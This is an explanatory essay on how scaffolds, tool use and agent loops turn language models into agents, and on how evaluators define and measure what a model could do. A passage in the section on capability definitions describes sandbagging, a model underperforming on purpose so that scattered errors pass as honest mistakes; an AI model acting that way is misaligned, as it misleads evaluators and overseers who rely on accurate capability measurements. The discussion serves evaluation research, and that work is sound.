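# What AI models could do and what they do without human help: how scaffolding narrows the gap and how to measure the rest

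## What is a language model by itself, and what makes it an agent?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, then trains it further to follow instructions, and the result can answer questions, translate documents and write computer code. Companies increasingly sell these models as agents, connected to software that lets them repeatedly open files, run programs and search the web in pursuit of a goal. A model that fails a task by itself can complete it as an agent, so testing the model only by itself can miss abilities it has. This is especially important when testing for dangerous abilities.

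### A single call

Models work on tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word. In one call to a model, software converts the input text, called the prompt, into tokens. The model produces new tokens one at a time and then stops, and the software converts them back into text. The context window is the largest number of tokens that one call can hold, including both input and output. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, lists a context window of 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with at most 16,384 of those for output.

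Many recent models write out some reasoning before they answer, which also counts as output. In one example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, Claude Opus 5.5 uses 32 output tokens on a multiple-choice question whose answer is the single letter C. The reasoning can be very long, but the model receives no new information from outside while it reasons.

A model also keeps no memory from one call to the next. It retains what it learned in training, but each request is, in OpenAI's words, "independent and stateless". A chat application seems to remember the conversation because its software resends the earlier messages with each new one. OpenAI and Anthropic can both store the history on their servers, which saves the programmer some work but changes little else. OpenAI, for example, still bills all the earlier tokens as input each time.

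Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." By itself, a model can write an email or a program, but it cannot send the email or find out whether the program works.

### One repair, done twice

An invented example shows what follows from these limits. A shop keeps its prices in a file, and a short program, `total.py`, adds them up:

```python
import csv

def total(path):
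    with open(path) as f:
        rows = csv.reader(f)
        return sum(float(row[1]) for row in rows)
```

The program crashes on its test, which expects a total of 1290. The shopkeeper pastes the code into a prompt and adds, "This program fails its test. Fix it." The model receives only that text. Programs like this one often crash because the data file begins with a line of column headings, which the program tries to read as a number. So the model adds one line, `next(rows)`, to skip the headings, returns the new version with a sentence explaining the change, and stops.

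The guess is sensible, but the price file has no headings. Its first line is `lamp,40.00`. The error comes from the second line, `desk,"1,250.00"`, because Python cannot convert a number written with a comma. A more cautious model might have guarded against both causes, but it would still have been guessing, because nothing in the prompt showed which one was real.

Now the shopkeeper puts the same model inside a scaffold. A scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools, runs its actions, manages its memory and controls when it stops. The prompt now includes a description of each available tool, and the model can answer with a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that requests one of them. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the model requests a weather lookup by returning the tool's name (`get_weather`),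 an identifying code and the input "San Francisco, CA". The developer's program has to extract those three items and look up the weather.

For the repair, the scaffold offers three tools: one reads a file, one edits a file and one runs the test. The model and the scaffold then exchange text like this.

| Call | Text newly added to the prompt | Text the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General instructions, descriptions of the three tools, and the task: "`total.py` fails its test. Fix it." | `read_file("total.py")` |
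| 2 | The code of `total.py` | `run_test()` |
| 3 | `ValueError: could not convert string to float: '1,250.00'` | `edit_file("total.py", old='float(row[1])', new='float(row[1].replace(",", ""))')` |
| 4 | `File saved` | `run_test()` |
| 5 | `1 passed` | "The test passes now. Some prices contain commas, and the program removes them before adding." |

After each of the first four calls, the scaffold carries out the request and appends the request and its result to the prompt. By the third call, the prompt contains the offending number, which the model could not have worked out from the code alone. The fifth reply contains no tool call, so the scaffold stops.

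In the agent loop, the model chooses an action, the scaffold carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same steps for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, where a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. A loop can also end before the task is finished. Anthropic lists two such cases, a refusal by the model and an output that reaches its length limit, and many scaffolds also cap the number of rounds.

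*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in symbols. At step *t*, the scaffold holds a record of the run so far, *s*ₜ, and builds a prompt from it, *c*(*s*ₜ). The model returns an action *a*ₜ, sampled from the probabilities π(*a* | *c*(*s*ₜ)) that it assigns to possible continuations. The outside world produces a result *o*ₜ, and the scaffold combines *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ and *o*ₜ into the next record, *s*ₜ₊₁. The model has access only to the part of *s*ₜ that the scaffold puts in the prompt. If the scaffold discarded the error message after call 2, the model would generate its next action without that message.

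Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that recovery from errors is a property of the scaffold and not of the model, which seems too strong even for the small repair above. The scaffold delivered the error message, but the model requested a test run before changing anything and worked out the cause from one line of output. A weaker model could have received the same line and skipped the imaginary headings anyway. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, divides the work more evenly: the model supplies understanding, planning and proposals for action, while the scaffold supplies the observations, carries out the actions, and stores and checks the results.

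### What counts as an agent

An agent is a model together with a scaffold that lets it act repeatedly towards a goal. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly describes agent systems as at least one model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools.

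Definitions differ on whether tools alone make a model an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition and counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Willison, a programmer who writes widely about these systems, objects in *Building effective agents* to using the word for a model that merely has tools attached, and prefers a definition based on running tools in a loop. Guo and colleagues also require a loop, because an agent has to change its behaviour as results come in, which a single call to a model cannot do. The loop is the better dividing line for judging what a model can do without human help, because a model that could run the test only once before answering would have learned why the program failed but could not have checked its repair.

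The model reads the whole prompt again at every call, so the total number of tokens it reads grows faster than the prompt itself. If the first prompt in the repair holds 1,000 tokens and each round adds 200, the five calls read 1,000, 1,200, 1,400, 1,600 and 1,800 tokens, or 7,000 in total. After a hundred calls at that rate, the prompt would hold only 20,800 tokens, well inside the window of even an old model, but the model would have read about 1.09 million. Bolin explains that providers can reuse much of the computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, so the bill rises more slowly than the number of tokens read.

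Two limits therefore apply to an agent. The context window limits how much text each call can handle, and the token budget limits how much text, counted in tokens, the agent may read and write over the whole attempt before it must stop. A scaffold can get around the context window through context compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long run with a summary. Whoever pays for the run has to set the token budget, and the scaffold cannot get around it.

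### Tests, and work without human assistance

Evaluators measure models and agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, the tasks are to fix reported bugs in public Python projects. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a fix counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. An attempt, which many papers call a trial, is one run at one task. A model's output varies from run to run, so evaluators often run several attempts at each task. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that what it calls an "evaluation" is often called a benchmark elsewhere.

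A good scoring rule is based on what the agent did, not on its closing message. In an example from Anthropic, an agent ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, and the scorer should check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. In the shop example, the fifth reply isn't proof of success, so an evaluator would run the test again, preferably from a copy the agent couldn't have edited.

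An agent works without human assistance when a person sets the task and then nobody intervenes until the result is scored. During the run, nobody answers the agent's questions, hints that its last idea was poor, or approves one plan over another. People still write the scaffold, choose the tools, set the budget and make sure that the task can be done with the resources available, but they do this before the run.

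In everyday use, by contrast, users steer the agent. In Bolin's example, a user asks for a diagram, Codex adds one and stops, and the user replies that it isn't bad but the bike shed is missing. The agent then starts again with that correction in its prompt. Anthropic's researchers measured how common such steering was in the company's programming agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. The median stretch of work before the agent stopped lasted around 45 seconds. New users interrupted about 5% of these stretches and experienced users about 9%. The most common reason, in 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The agent also often stopped by itself. In 35% of these cases it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 12% it requested passwords or access that it lacked. These shares are rough because a Claude model sorted the reasons.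 By default, users also had to approve each action.

Anthropic's researchers contrast these figures with tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with no human interaction during the run. The researchers point out that the five hours can't be compared directly with the 45 seconds, because the first is how long a person would need and the second is how long the agent ran. The conditions also differ. In everyday use, a success may depend heavily on the user, who may even do the scaffold's job by hand, for instance by running a program and pasting the error message back into a chat window. An agent working unassisted in a test may fail because it lacks a single fact that any colleague would have supplied in a sentence.

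A score belongs to a model in a particular setup, including its scaffold, tools, budget and amount of human help, but people usually report it as a property of the model alone. Zhang and colleagues cite results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software repairs, where the model scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. In extreme cases, the choice of model may hardly affect the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) documents a case where the scaffold made the decisions that counted and seven different models submitted identical answers. Some evaluators respond by running every model in one plain scaffold, as *Claw-Eval* (2026) did with 14 models, reasoning that a score from inside a commercial product partly measures that product's engineering. This makes the comparison fairer, but the ranking still holds only for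 that scaffold, and a model that scores low in it might have succeeded in another.

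## What does it mean to say that a model could do a task?

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts to fix a difficult bug without human help, and three succeed. Whether the model "could" fix the bug depends on what the word means. In the strictest sense, a model could do a task only if it succeeds reliably in the tested setup, which this one does not. In a weaker sense, one success in many attempts is enough, so this model could fix the bug. The word can also refer to setups that nobody has tested. In that sense, a model could do a task if a plausible enhancement would enable it to; this agent, for example, might fix the bug most of the time with a better search tool or a larger token budget. In the weakest sense, a model could do a task if it is possible to write some program around it, however strange, that completes the task.

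The right sense of "could" depends on who is using the model. A firm that wants an agent to do its accounts needs reliable success, but an attacker who can try a thousand times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, needs to succeed only once. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates these cases with two thresholds on a model's chance of solving a task. Below a tiny value ε, success is practically impossible, and above a higher value δ, it is reliable. The bug above falls in between, where results vary most from run to run.

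Different senses also require different tests. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that evaluators need large samples to measure an agent's average performance, but not to find the best it can achieve. To find the best, the paper recommends a few long attempts in which people clear away incidental obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs. Such a run can show what a model could do, but not what the agent does without help.

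### Any computation at all

In the weakest sense, a model could do anything a computer could do. The proof uses a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program if someone writes the program on its tape.

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B as the rule table of such a machine, with 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. Ordinary software stores the tape and tracks the current position. At each step it sends the model a prompt that contains the rule for the current state and the symbol at that position. The model returns the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. For example, if the machine is in state A and reads a 0, the correct reply is to write 0,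 move right and go to state B. The software carries this out and sends the next prompt.

Fifteen states and two symbols would give 30 prompts, but one state has the same rule for both symbols, so only 29 can arise. With randomness switched off, the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, so Schuurmans could complete the proof by checking all 29 replies. Given unlimited memory and time, this combination can carry out any computation.

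That has almost no bearing on practice. To fix a bug in this way, a person would first have to write a bug-fixing program and encode it on the tape. The model would only look up rules in a table, which a few lines of ordinary code could do, and each call would advance the machine by one step. Even for this lookup, Schuurmans found that the method failed with some of the models tested, and that replies to rules of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else" were unreliable.

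Later proofs make universality look even less informative. The first proof relied partly on outside software to interpret the model's replies, so Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the separate memory and found a single prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a similar machine. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, then extended the result to untrained models with random weights. They trained separate networks to translate the machine's symbols into inputs that made the untrained model give the right outputs. An untrained model can't answer even simple questions in English, so knowing that a model is universal doesn't help predict which tasks it will complete.

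Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves what they call programmability, which is how easy it is to find a prompt that produces a desired behaviour. They also argue that when models fail at planning or reasoning, the prompt is in principle at fault, because a suitable prompt must exist for any computable behaviour. But an evaluator needs to know whether anyone could find that prompt with reasonable effort and without already having the solution.

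### The elicitation gap

Elicitation is the work done after training to get a model to show the ability it has. The elicitation gap measures how much ability a test has missed. Let *S*(*x*, *b*) be a model's score in setup *x* with budget *b*, where the setup includes the prompt, the tools, the scaffold and any fine-tuning, which is a short period of further training. If the evaluator tested setup *x*₀ with budget *b*₀, the gap for a class *C* of setups and budgets is

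*G*(*C*) = max *S*(*x*, *b*) − *S*(*x*₀, *b*₀),

where the maximum is the best score over every combination in *C*.

In a hypothetical example, a model solves 20% of a benchmark's tasks from a plain prompt, 45% in an agent loop, 60% in the same loop with ten times the tokens, and 70% when it is also fine-tuned. Each row of the table adds one enhancement to the class.

| Most powerful setup in the class | Best score | Gap if the evaluator tested the plain prompt | Gap if the evaluator tested the basic loop |
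|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 20% | 0 points | Not applicable |
| Agent loop | 45% | 25 points | 0 points |
| Loop with ten times the tokens | 60% | 40 points | 15 points |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 70% | 50 points | 25 points |

The size of the gap depends on which class of setups is allowed. A gap of 25 points could mean that the evaluator never tried a loop, or that they used one but neither raised the budget nor fine-tuned the model. If the class included every possible program, the gap from the plain prompt would be 80 points, because somebody could write all the answers into the scaffold. A useful class therefore limits money, time and skill, and excludes setups whose builders already had the answers.

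*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, similarly argues that a capability claim that doesn't say how the researchers elicited the capability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Even when a claim names the class, evaluators know only the best score they have found so far, which may be below the maximum. Unless luck inflated that score, the true gap is at least as large as the measured one.

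Whether fine-tuning belongs in the class is controversial, because it changes the model. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. By that definition, the last ten points in the example might be new ability. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, likewise treat a fine-tuned model as a different model, but they add that if fine-tuning takes very little computing compared with the original training, its success is indirect evidence that the ability was already there. For a safety decision, the resources fine-tuning takes may matter more than whether the ability is new. If an attacker could add the last ten points with few resources, the evaluator should include fine-tuning in the class.

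### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have long had to decide whether a person who fails at something lacks the knowledge or just didn't apply it. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a particular occasion. English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed", although they know the right form. They also know the grammar of sentences such as "The cat that the dog that the boy fed chased ran away", but lose track of them because they run out of working memory.

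Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes how psychologists use this distinction. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but when researchers showed them objects that seemed to float unsupported, they stared for longer, as if surprised. Their poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. In other cases, the failure remains after the obstacle is removed. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made a real lack of competence much more likely. Firestone recommends testing machines the same way, by removing the obstacles peculiar to them and seeing whether the failure remains.

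Some of those obstacles are easy to overlook. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may have received the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares this to a failure of perception, because the model never received the individual letters directly. Comparisons with people can also be unfair. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human participants may get instructions and practice trials while the models get neither.

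*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) measured how much such obstacles matter. The researchers tested 13 openly available models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in two ways on each of four kinds of task. For grammar, they asked the model which of two sentences was more correct, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and the same sentence ending in "chairs". They also compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities generally gave better results than asking, and its advantage was larger in smaller models. The same pattern held for predicting the last word of a passage and for number puzzles, where the two methods were writing an answer and choosing one from a list.

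On trick word problems, the effect of model size was not statistically significant, and one family of models, Pythia, showed little change with size on several tasks. The number puzzle results are harder to interpret because a model can sometimes guess the right answer from a list but almost never when it has to write the answer itself. The grammar result avoids this problem because both methods offered two options. When Hu and Frank tested a single model on two of the tasks at different points in its training, the less demanding method also revealed its ability earlier. A small model's failure on a demanding test is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

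An evaluator can locate a failure more directly by supplying the results of the steps that come before it. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, measures success at a task when the model is given nothing, the correct results of the earlier steps, or false ones. In the shop repair, an evaluator could give the model no error message, the real one or a misleading one. If the model repaired the program only when given the real message, it would be good at fixing faults but weak at finding them.

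Some researchers doubt that the distinction applies to language models. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that more time or working memory would help a person with a nested sentence, but that there is no reason to expect either to change how a current model handles one. That may be right about grammar, but it is much less convincing for agents. Claude Opus 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Pro in Claude Code than in a standard scaffold, so at least the lower score understated what the model could do.

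People can also excuse any failure by claiming that the model has a hidden competence, and a high score can mislead too. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which an older model, GPT-3.5, scored higher on two logic benchmarks when the prompt told it to avoid logical reasoning. The extra correct answers are hard to attribute to logical reasoning.

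### Success when trying

Harding and Sharadin's definition is meant to handle both kinds of mistake. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. More exactly, there must be some background conditions under which the model's output is reliably correct, across examples of the task, whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. These conditions include the prompt, the sampling method and the scaffold.

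"Trying" here doesn't imply intention. The proposed test is to vary the question. Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, and should stay the same when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?"

The first case is a model that needs a tool. In the shop repair, the model guessed wrong from the code alone and succeeded once it could run the test. The tool is one of the background conditions, so if the model succeeded as reliably on similar faults, it would have the capability. That seems right, but by the same reasoning, a model that passes every multiplication to a calculator can multiply, although the calculator does all the multiplying. Harding and Sharadin admit that the boundary of a model is largely a matter of convention, and suggest that an especially complex scaffold creates a new model, but they don't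 specify how complex it has to be. It is safer to include the tool when describing the capability, and say that the model can give correct products with a calculator.

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts fails the reliability condition. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could produce a correct proof by chance, but nobody would say it can prove theorems. A real model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is different if its failed attempts are also directed at the problem. If a scaffold ran 5,000 independent attempts and an automatic checker picked out any correct one, the scaffold would find a solution about 99% of the time. Since the sampling method is a background condition, the model would then arguably have the capability. Without a checker, nobody would know which of the 5,000 answers to use. The required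 reliability also varies with the task, and for some harmful outputs a single success may be cause for concern.

The definition works best when the scaffold contains the answer. If the prompt reads "Whatever I ask, output 57", the model gives the right sum for 23 and 34 every time, but it gives the same answer for 24 and 34, so it wasn't adding. Schuurmans's Turing machine fails the definition for a similar reason. If its tape held a program for sorting names, the best explanation of each reply would be that the model was applying a rule from a table, and the sorting would come from whoever wrote the program.

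*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes a different check, removing the scaffold. It describes two systems that both score 80% at retrieving facts. Without its scaffold, one falls to 65%, which suggests that the scaffold was extending a real ability. The other falls to 20%, because it had only been matching text stored in its context window. However, this check can underestimate models that need tools. A model may do far worse at repairing code when it can't run tests, but that doesn't show that the test-running tool contained the repair. Changing the questions is more informative, provided that some of the new ones have answers the scaffold's builders couldn't have stored.

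Refusals complicate this definition. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly makes models less likely to try, without removing the ability. Evaluators should therefore not count a refusal as evidence of inability. But if, after this training, no prompt could get the model to try, it would be natural to say that it had lost the ability, even though it might still succeed if it tried. Philosophers have raised the same objection to similar definitions of human ability. One amendment Harding and Sharadin could adopt requires that the model be able to do the task through an action it is likely to take.

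Sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, can also mislead the behavioural test. A model that always gave an answer one below the true sum would respond to changes in the numbers but not in the wording, so it would pass as a model that tries to add and fails. An evaluator might notice such a regular error, but scattered errors would be much harder to tell from honest mistakes. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't settle what a model was doing, and that evaluators may have to examine its internal workings.

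### Does the ability belong to the model or to the whole system?

All of this assumes that a model has abilities of its own. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposed framework for tracking AI progress, recommends evaluating the whole system instead. Developers often don't disclose how their products work, so outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest of the system. The paper argues that even if they could, testing the bare model would become less and less informative about how the product performs in use. It acknowledges that unrestricted access to tools can make a result hard to interpret, and recommends that any people used for comparison at least have the same tools.

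This is a good argument for testing products as people use them. But a score for a complete system applies only to that system, and the same model may go into thousands of others, many of them not yet built. Saying that a model could do a task is a prediction about those systems, and the prediction can be tested once the speaker names the class of setups. Safety decisions often depend on such predictions. Harding and Sharadin consider a product whose filter blocks every harmful output of a certain kind. The product can't produce that output, but the model inside it still can, and anyone who obtained the weights could run them without the filter.

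## How do tools and agent loops repair a model's failures?

In the shop repair, one line of test output led the model from a wrong guess to a working fix. Most parts of a scaffold make up for a particular failure, such as lacking a fact, misusing a command, running out of context space or stopping too soon. Each part also uses extra resources, usually tokens, and several cause new failures.

### Tools

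A model by itself can't look up facts missing from its training data or act on the outside world. Older models also made many arithmetic mistakes and couldn't give the current date. Tools let a model pass this work to other software. A search engine finds missing facts, a calculator does arithmetic, and a command line changes files.

Researchers first had to teach models to use tools. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) learned to search the web by imitating people and through reinforcement learning, and people preferred its answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) needed only a handful of examples for each tool. They had GPT-J, a small model with 6.7 billion parameters, insert possible tool calls into ordinary text. They ran each call and kept it only if it made the next words easier to predict. Specifically, they required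 *L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is a chosen threshold, *L*⁺ is the model's prediction error when it has the call and its result, and *L*⁻ is the lower of its errors with no call and with a call but no result. For example, using a calculator to divide 400 by 1,400 helps the model predict the "29%" in "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test".

They then fine-tuned the model on the text with the useful calls added. Whenever the finished model wrote a call, the software paused the model, ran the tool, inserted the result and let the model continue. On three sets of statements with a missing fact, the model scored 5 to 19 points above the best GPT-J model without tools and beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times its size.

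Toolformer made at most one call per input. Current agents make many, and a scaffold can offer a new tool just by describing it in the prompt, but these descriptions take up context. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven current scaffolds, nearly all built for programming. It reports that a March 2026 version of Claude Code has 43 tools but describes only a core set at the start, and gives the model a search tool to find the rest.

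### The reason-and-act loop

One tool call isn't enough when the right next step depends on its result. In *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a model alternates between writing a thought and requesting an action, and the scaffold returns an observation after each action. Formally, the paper expands the set of possible actions to include any text, so a thought is also an action. It doesn't affect the external environment, but it stays in the prompt and can guide later steps. To answer questions using Wikipedia, the model could search for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer.

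Yao and colleagues tested ReAct with PaLM 540B, a Google model from 2022, and put a few worked examples in the prompt. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, ReAct's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of earlier systems trained for such tasks. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several pages, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning without tools, scoring 27.4% against 29.4%. To find out why, they read 50 wrong answers from each method. Invented facts caused 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none with ReAct. But reasoning errors caused 47% of the failures with ReAct, compared with 16% with reasoning alone, partly because the model sometimes kept repeating the same thoughts and actions.

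Whether the alternation itself helped is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the success in ALFWorld to worked examples that closely resembled the tasks, and reports that changes as small as using synonyms could disrupt the method. This is a strong objection to the original prompts, but it doesn't affect the case for returning results to the model. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train planning, tool use and recovery from errors into the model, which reduces the need for worked examples. All eleven scaffolds in Barbaste and colleagues' study still use some version of the loop.

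Several of them also guard against the repetition that Yao and colleagues observed. Google's Gemini CLI stops after five identical tool calls and, after 30 turns, has a model periodically check for loops. A guard like this can misfire, since an agent waiting for a slow program may have good reason to check its status five times with the same command.

### Interfaces designed for models

A model with the right tools may still use them badly. The standard Linux command line makes it awkward to change several lines in the middle of a file, and an edit that goes wrong may produce no message. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave models a small set of simpler commands. One shows a file 100 lines at a time. Search commands return at most 50 matches, and if there are more, the scaffold suggests a narrower search. The edit command replaces a range of lines, displays the result and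 runs a syntax checker. If the edit would introduce a serious error, the scaffold discards it, shows the model what went wrong and prompts it to try again.

In 2024, SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo fixed 12.47% of the 2,294 bugs in the original SWE-bench. The best earlier system, which retrieved relevant files and had Claude 3 Opus write the fix in one go, had fixed 3.8%. GPT-4 Turbo had fixed only 1.3% by that method. Yang and colleagues then tested SWE-agent on a subset of 300 bugs, changing one part of it at a time.

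| Version of SWE-agent | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| Every old tool result kept in full | 15.0% |
| Whole file displayed instead of 100 lines | 12.7% |
| Search that displays one match at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

Three percentage points is only nine bugs, so the smaller differences could be chance. The one-at-a-time search did worse than having no search commands at all. Yang and colleagues copied it from editors made for people, who glance at a few matches and move on. The model tended to step through every match until it used up its budget or context window.

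Later scaffolds have replaced SWE-agent's commands, but many still adapt the interface to the model. OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, gives GPT models one editing tool and other models a different one.

### Compaction and notes

A long run eventually fills the context window. SWE-agent delayed this by shortening all but the last five tool results to one line each. As the table shows, this also seems to have improved the score, perhaps because old results can distract a model or show it code it has since changed.

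Seven of the eleven current scaffolds also use context compaction. Claude Code starts compacting when it estimates that the prompt is within 13,000 tokens of the limit. It removes any images, asks the model to summarise the conversation, continues from the summary and reloads up to five files.

Compaction requires an extra model call and loses whatever the summary leaves out. Suppose the shopkeeper had said in the first message that `total.py` must still accept last year's price files. If the summary omitted this, the agent could later break support for the old files, and its prompt would contain no sign that anything was missing. Some scaffolds try to prevent such losses. Mistral Vibe copies the user's earlier messages into the new prompt beside the summary. Hermes, an open-source scaffold from Nous Research, keeps the whole transcript in a database that the agent can search.

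An agent can also write notes to a file. These notes survive compaction and can carry over to later sessions. They take up room in the prompt too, so Hermes limits its main memory file to 2,200 characters. A wrong note also goes into every later prompt until someone corrects it.

### Separate planning

A model may start changing files before it has read enough of them. A planning stage prevents this by letting the agent read but not edit until it has written a plan. The scaffolds from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral all have a planning stage. In Mistral's, the agent can write only to the plan file until the plan has passed review. The reviewer is normally the user, so an evaluator who wants to test an agent without human help has to skip or automate the review.

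The plan then stays in the prompt, where it can mislead the agent once the facts have changed. In the shop repair, a plan written before the first test run to skip the column headings would still point the agent towards the wrong fix after the error message arrived. A scaffold can reduce this risk by prompting the agent to write a new plan after an unexpected result.

It is hard to tell how often agents fixate on an early plan. Barbaste and colleagues describe the planning modes but don't run the scaffolds on any tasks. SWE-agent's successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while its failures averaged 21. Agents sticking with a bad approach could explain the difference, but so could harder bugs taking longer.

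### Rating several actions before one is executed

An ordinary agent loop carries out whatever action the model writes first, and one bad action can make the next ones harder. Yang and colleagues found that SWE-agent's attempts at an edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failure. Some of that drop is probably because some bugs are harder to fix.

At each step, Triframe, a scaffold from METR, has the model propose several candidate actions, uses further model calls to rate them, and executes the one with the best rating. In the shop repair, the candidates might be to skip the first line, to remove commas from the prices, and to run the test. Good ratings would favour the test, because it reveals the cause without changing anything.

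With three proposals and two ratings, each step takes five calls instead of the plain loop's one. The model also rates its own proposals, so if it mistakenly treats the file as having headings, it may give the wrong edit the top rating every time.

### Subagents

Searching a large project can fill the prompt with text that the agent will never need again. A subagent is a second agent that does one part of the job in its own context window and reports back. In OpenCode, the main agent gets only the subagent's final message, so a subagent can read fifty files and add just one paragraph to the main agent's prompt. Subagents can also work in parallel, and Codex can start one for every row of a spreadsheet. Nine of the eleven scaffolds support subagents in some form.

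Subagents can use a lot of tokens. Barbaste and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a research system with several agents beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, but used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Splitting up the work also loses any context that the main agent fails to pass on or that the subagent leaves out of its report. Codex partly remedies this by letting the subagent inherit either the whole conversation or only its last few turns, though inheriting all of it uses up some of the context window space that the subagent was supposed to save.

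### Checking the work

The plain loop stops at the first reply without a tool call, so it accepts a model's claim of success even if the model has tested nothing. It can also stop by accident if the model writes "Next I'll run the tests" but leaves out the call, because the loop treats that sentence as the final answer.

Scaffolds can check a model's work at different points. Aider, one of the older open-source scaffolds, looks for syntax errors and failed tests after the model's edits and sends any problems back, by default up to three times. Hermes checks when the agent tries to finish, and makes it continue if it has changed code without producing fresh evidence that the code works. OpenHands can have a second model read the record of the run and decide whether the agent has met the goal.

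All of this takes time and tokens, and a check catches only the errors it tests for. If the agent writes its own test, it may build the same misunderstanding into both the program and the test. Checks also can't help once the agent reaches a spending limit. Yang and colleagues allowed SWE-agent $4 per bug, after which the scaffold submitted whatever edits existed.

### Choosing among finished attempts

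Since results vary from run to run, a scaffold can make several complete attempts and choose one. In one comparison, Yao and colleagues sampled 21 lines of reasoning from PaLM for each question and took the most common answer. This raised the HotpotQA score from 29.4% to 33.4%, but took roughly 21 times as much generated text.

The system also treated disagreement among its answers as a sign that it might be wrong. If fewer than half of the answers agreed, it switched to ReAct and looked the facts up. On Fever, a benchmark of claims to check against Wikipedia, this combination scored 64.6%, compared with 60.4% for voting alone and 60.9% for ReAct alone.

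Voting works for short answers, but two correct programs rarely match word for word. For code, the scaffold can instead run tests on each attempt or have a model compare the attempts. Each attempt also needs its own copy of the files, and some actions can't be repeated, since an agent can't send 21 versions of an email and then choose the best. Triframe's method still works for such actions because it compares them before the agent takes any of them.

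### What current scaffolds contain

The eleven scaffolds that Barbaste and colleagues studied vary widely in size. Codex has about 1.1 million lines of code, while the core of mini-SWE-agent, a research scaffold from Princeton and Stanford, has about 100.

| Part | In mini-SWE-agent | In a larger scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | One, which runs shell commands | Claude Code: 43, most of them described only on request |
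| Context | Keeps everything | Gemini CLI: summarises at half the model's limit and keeps the latest 30% word for word |
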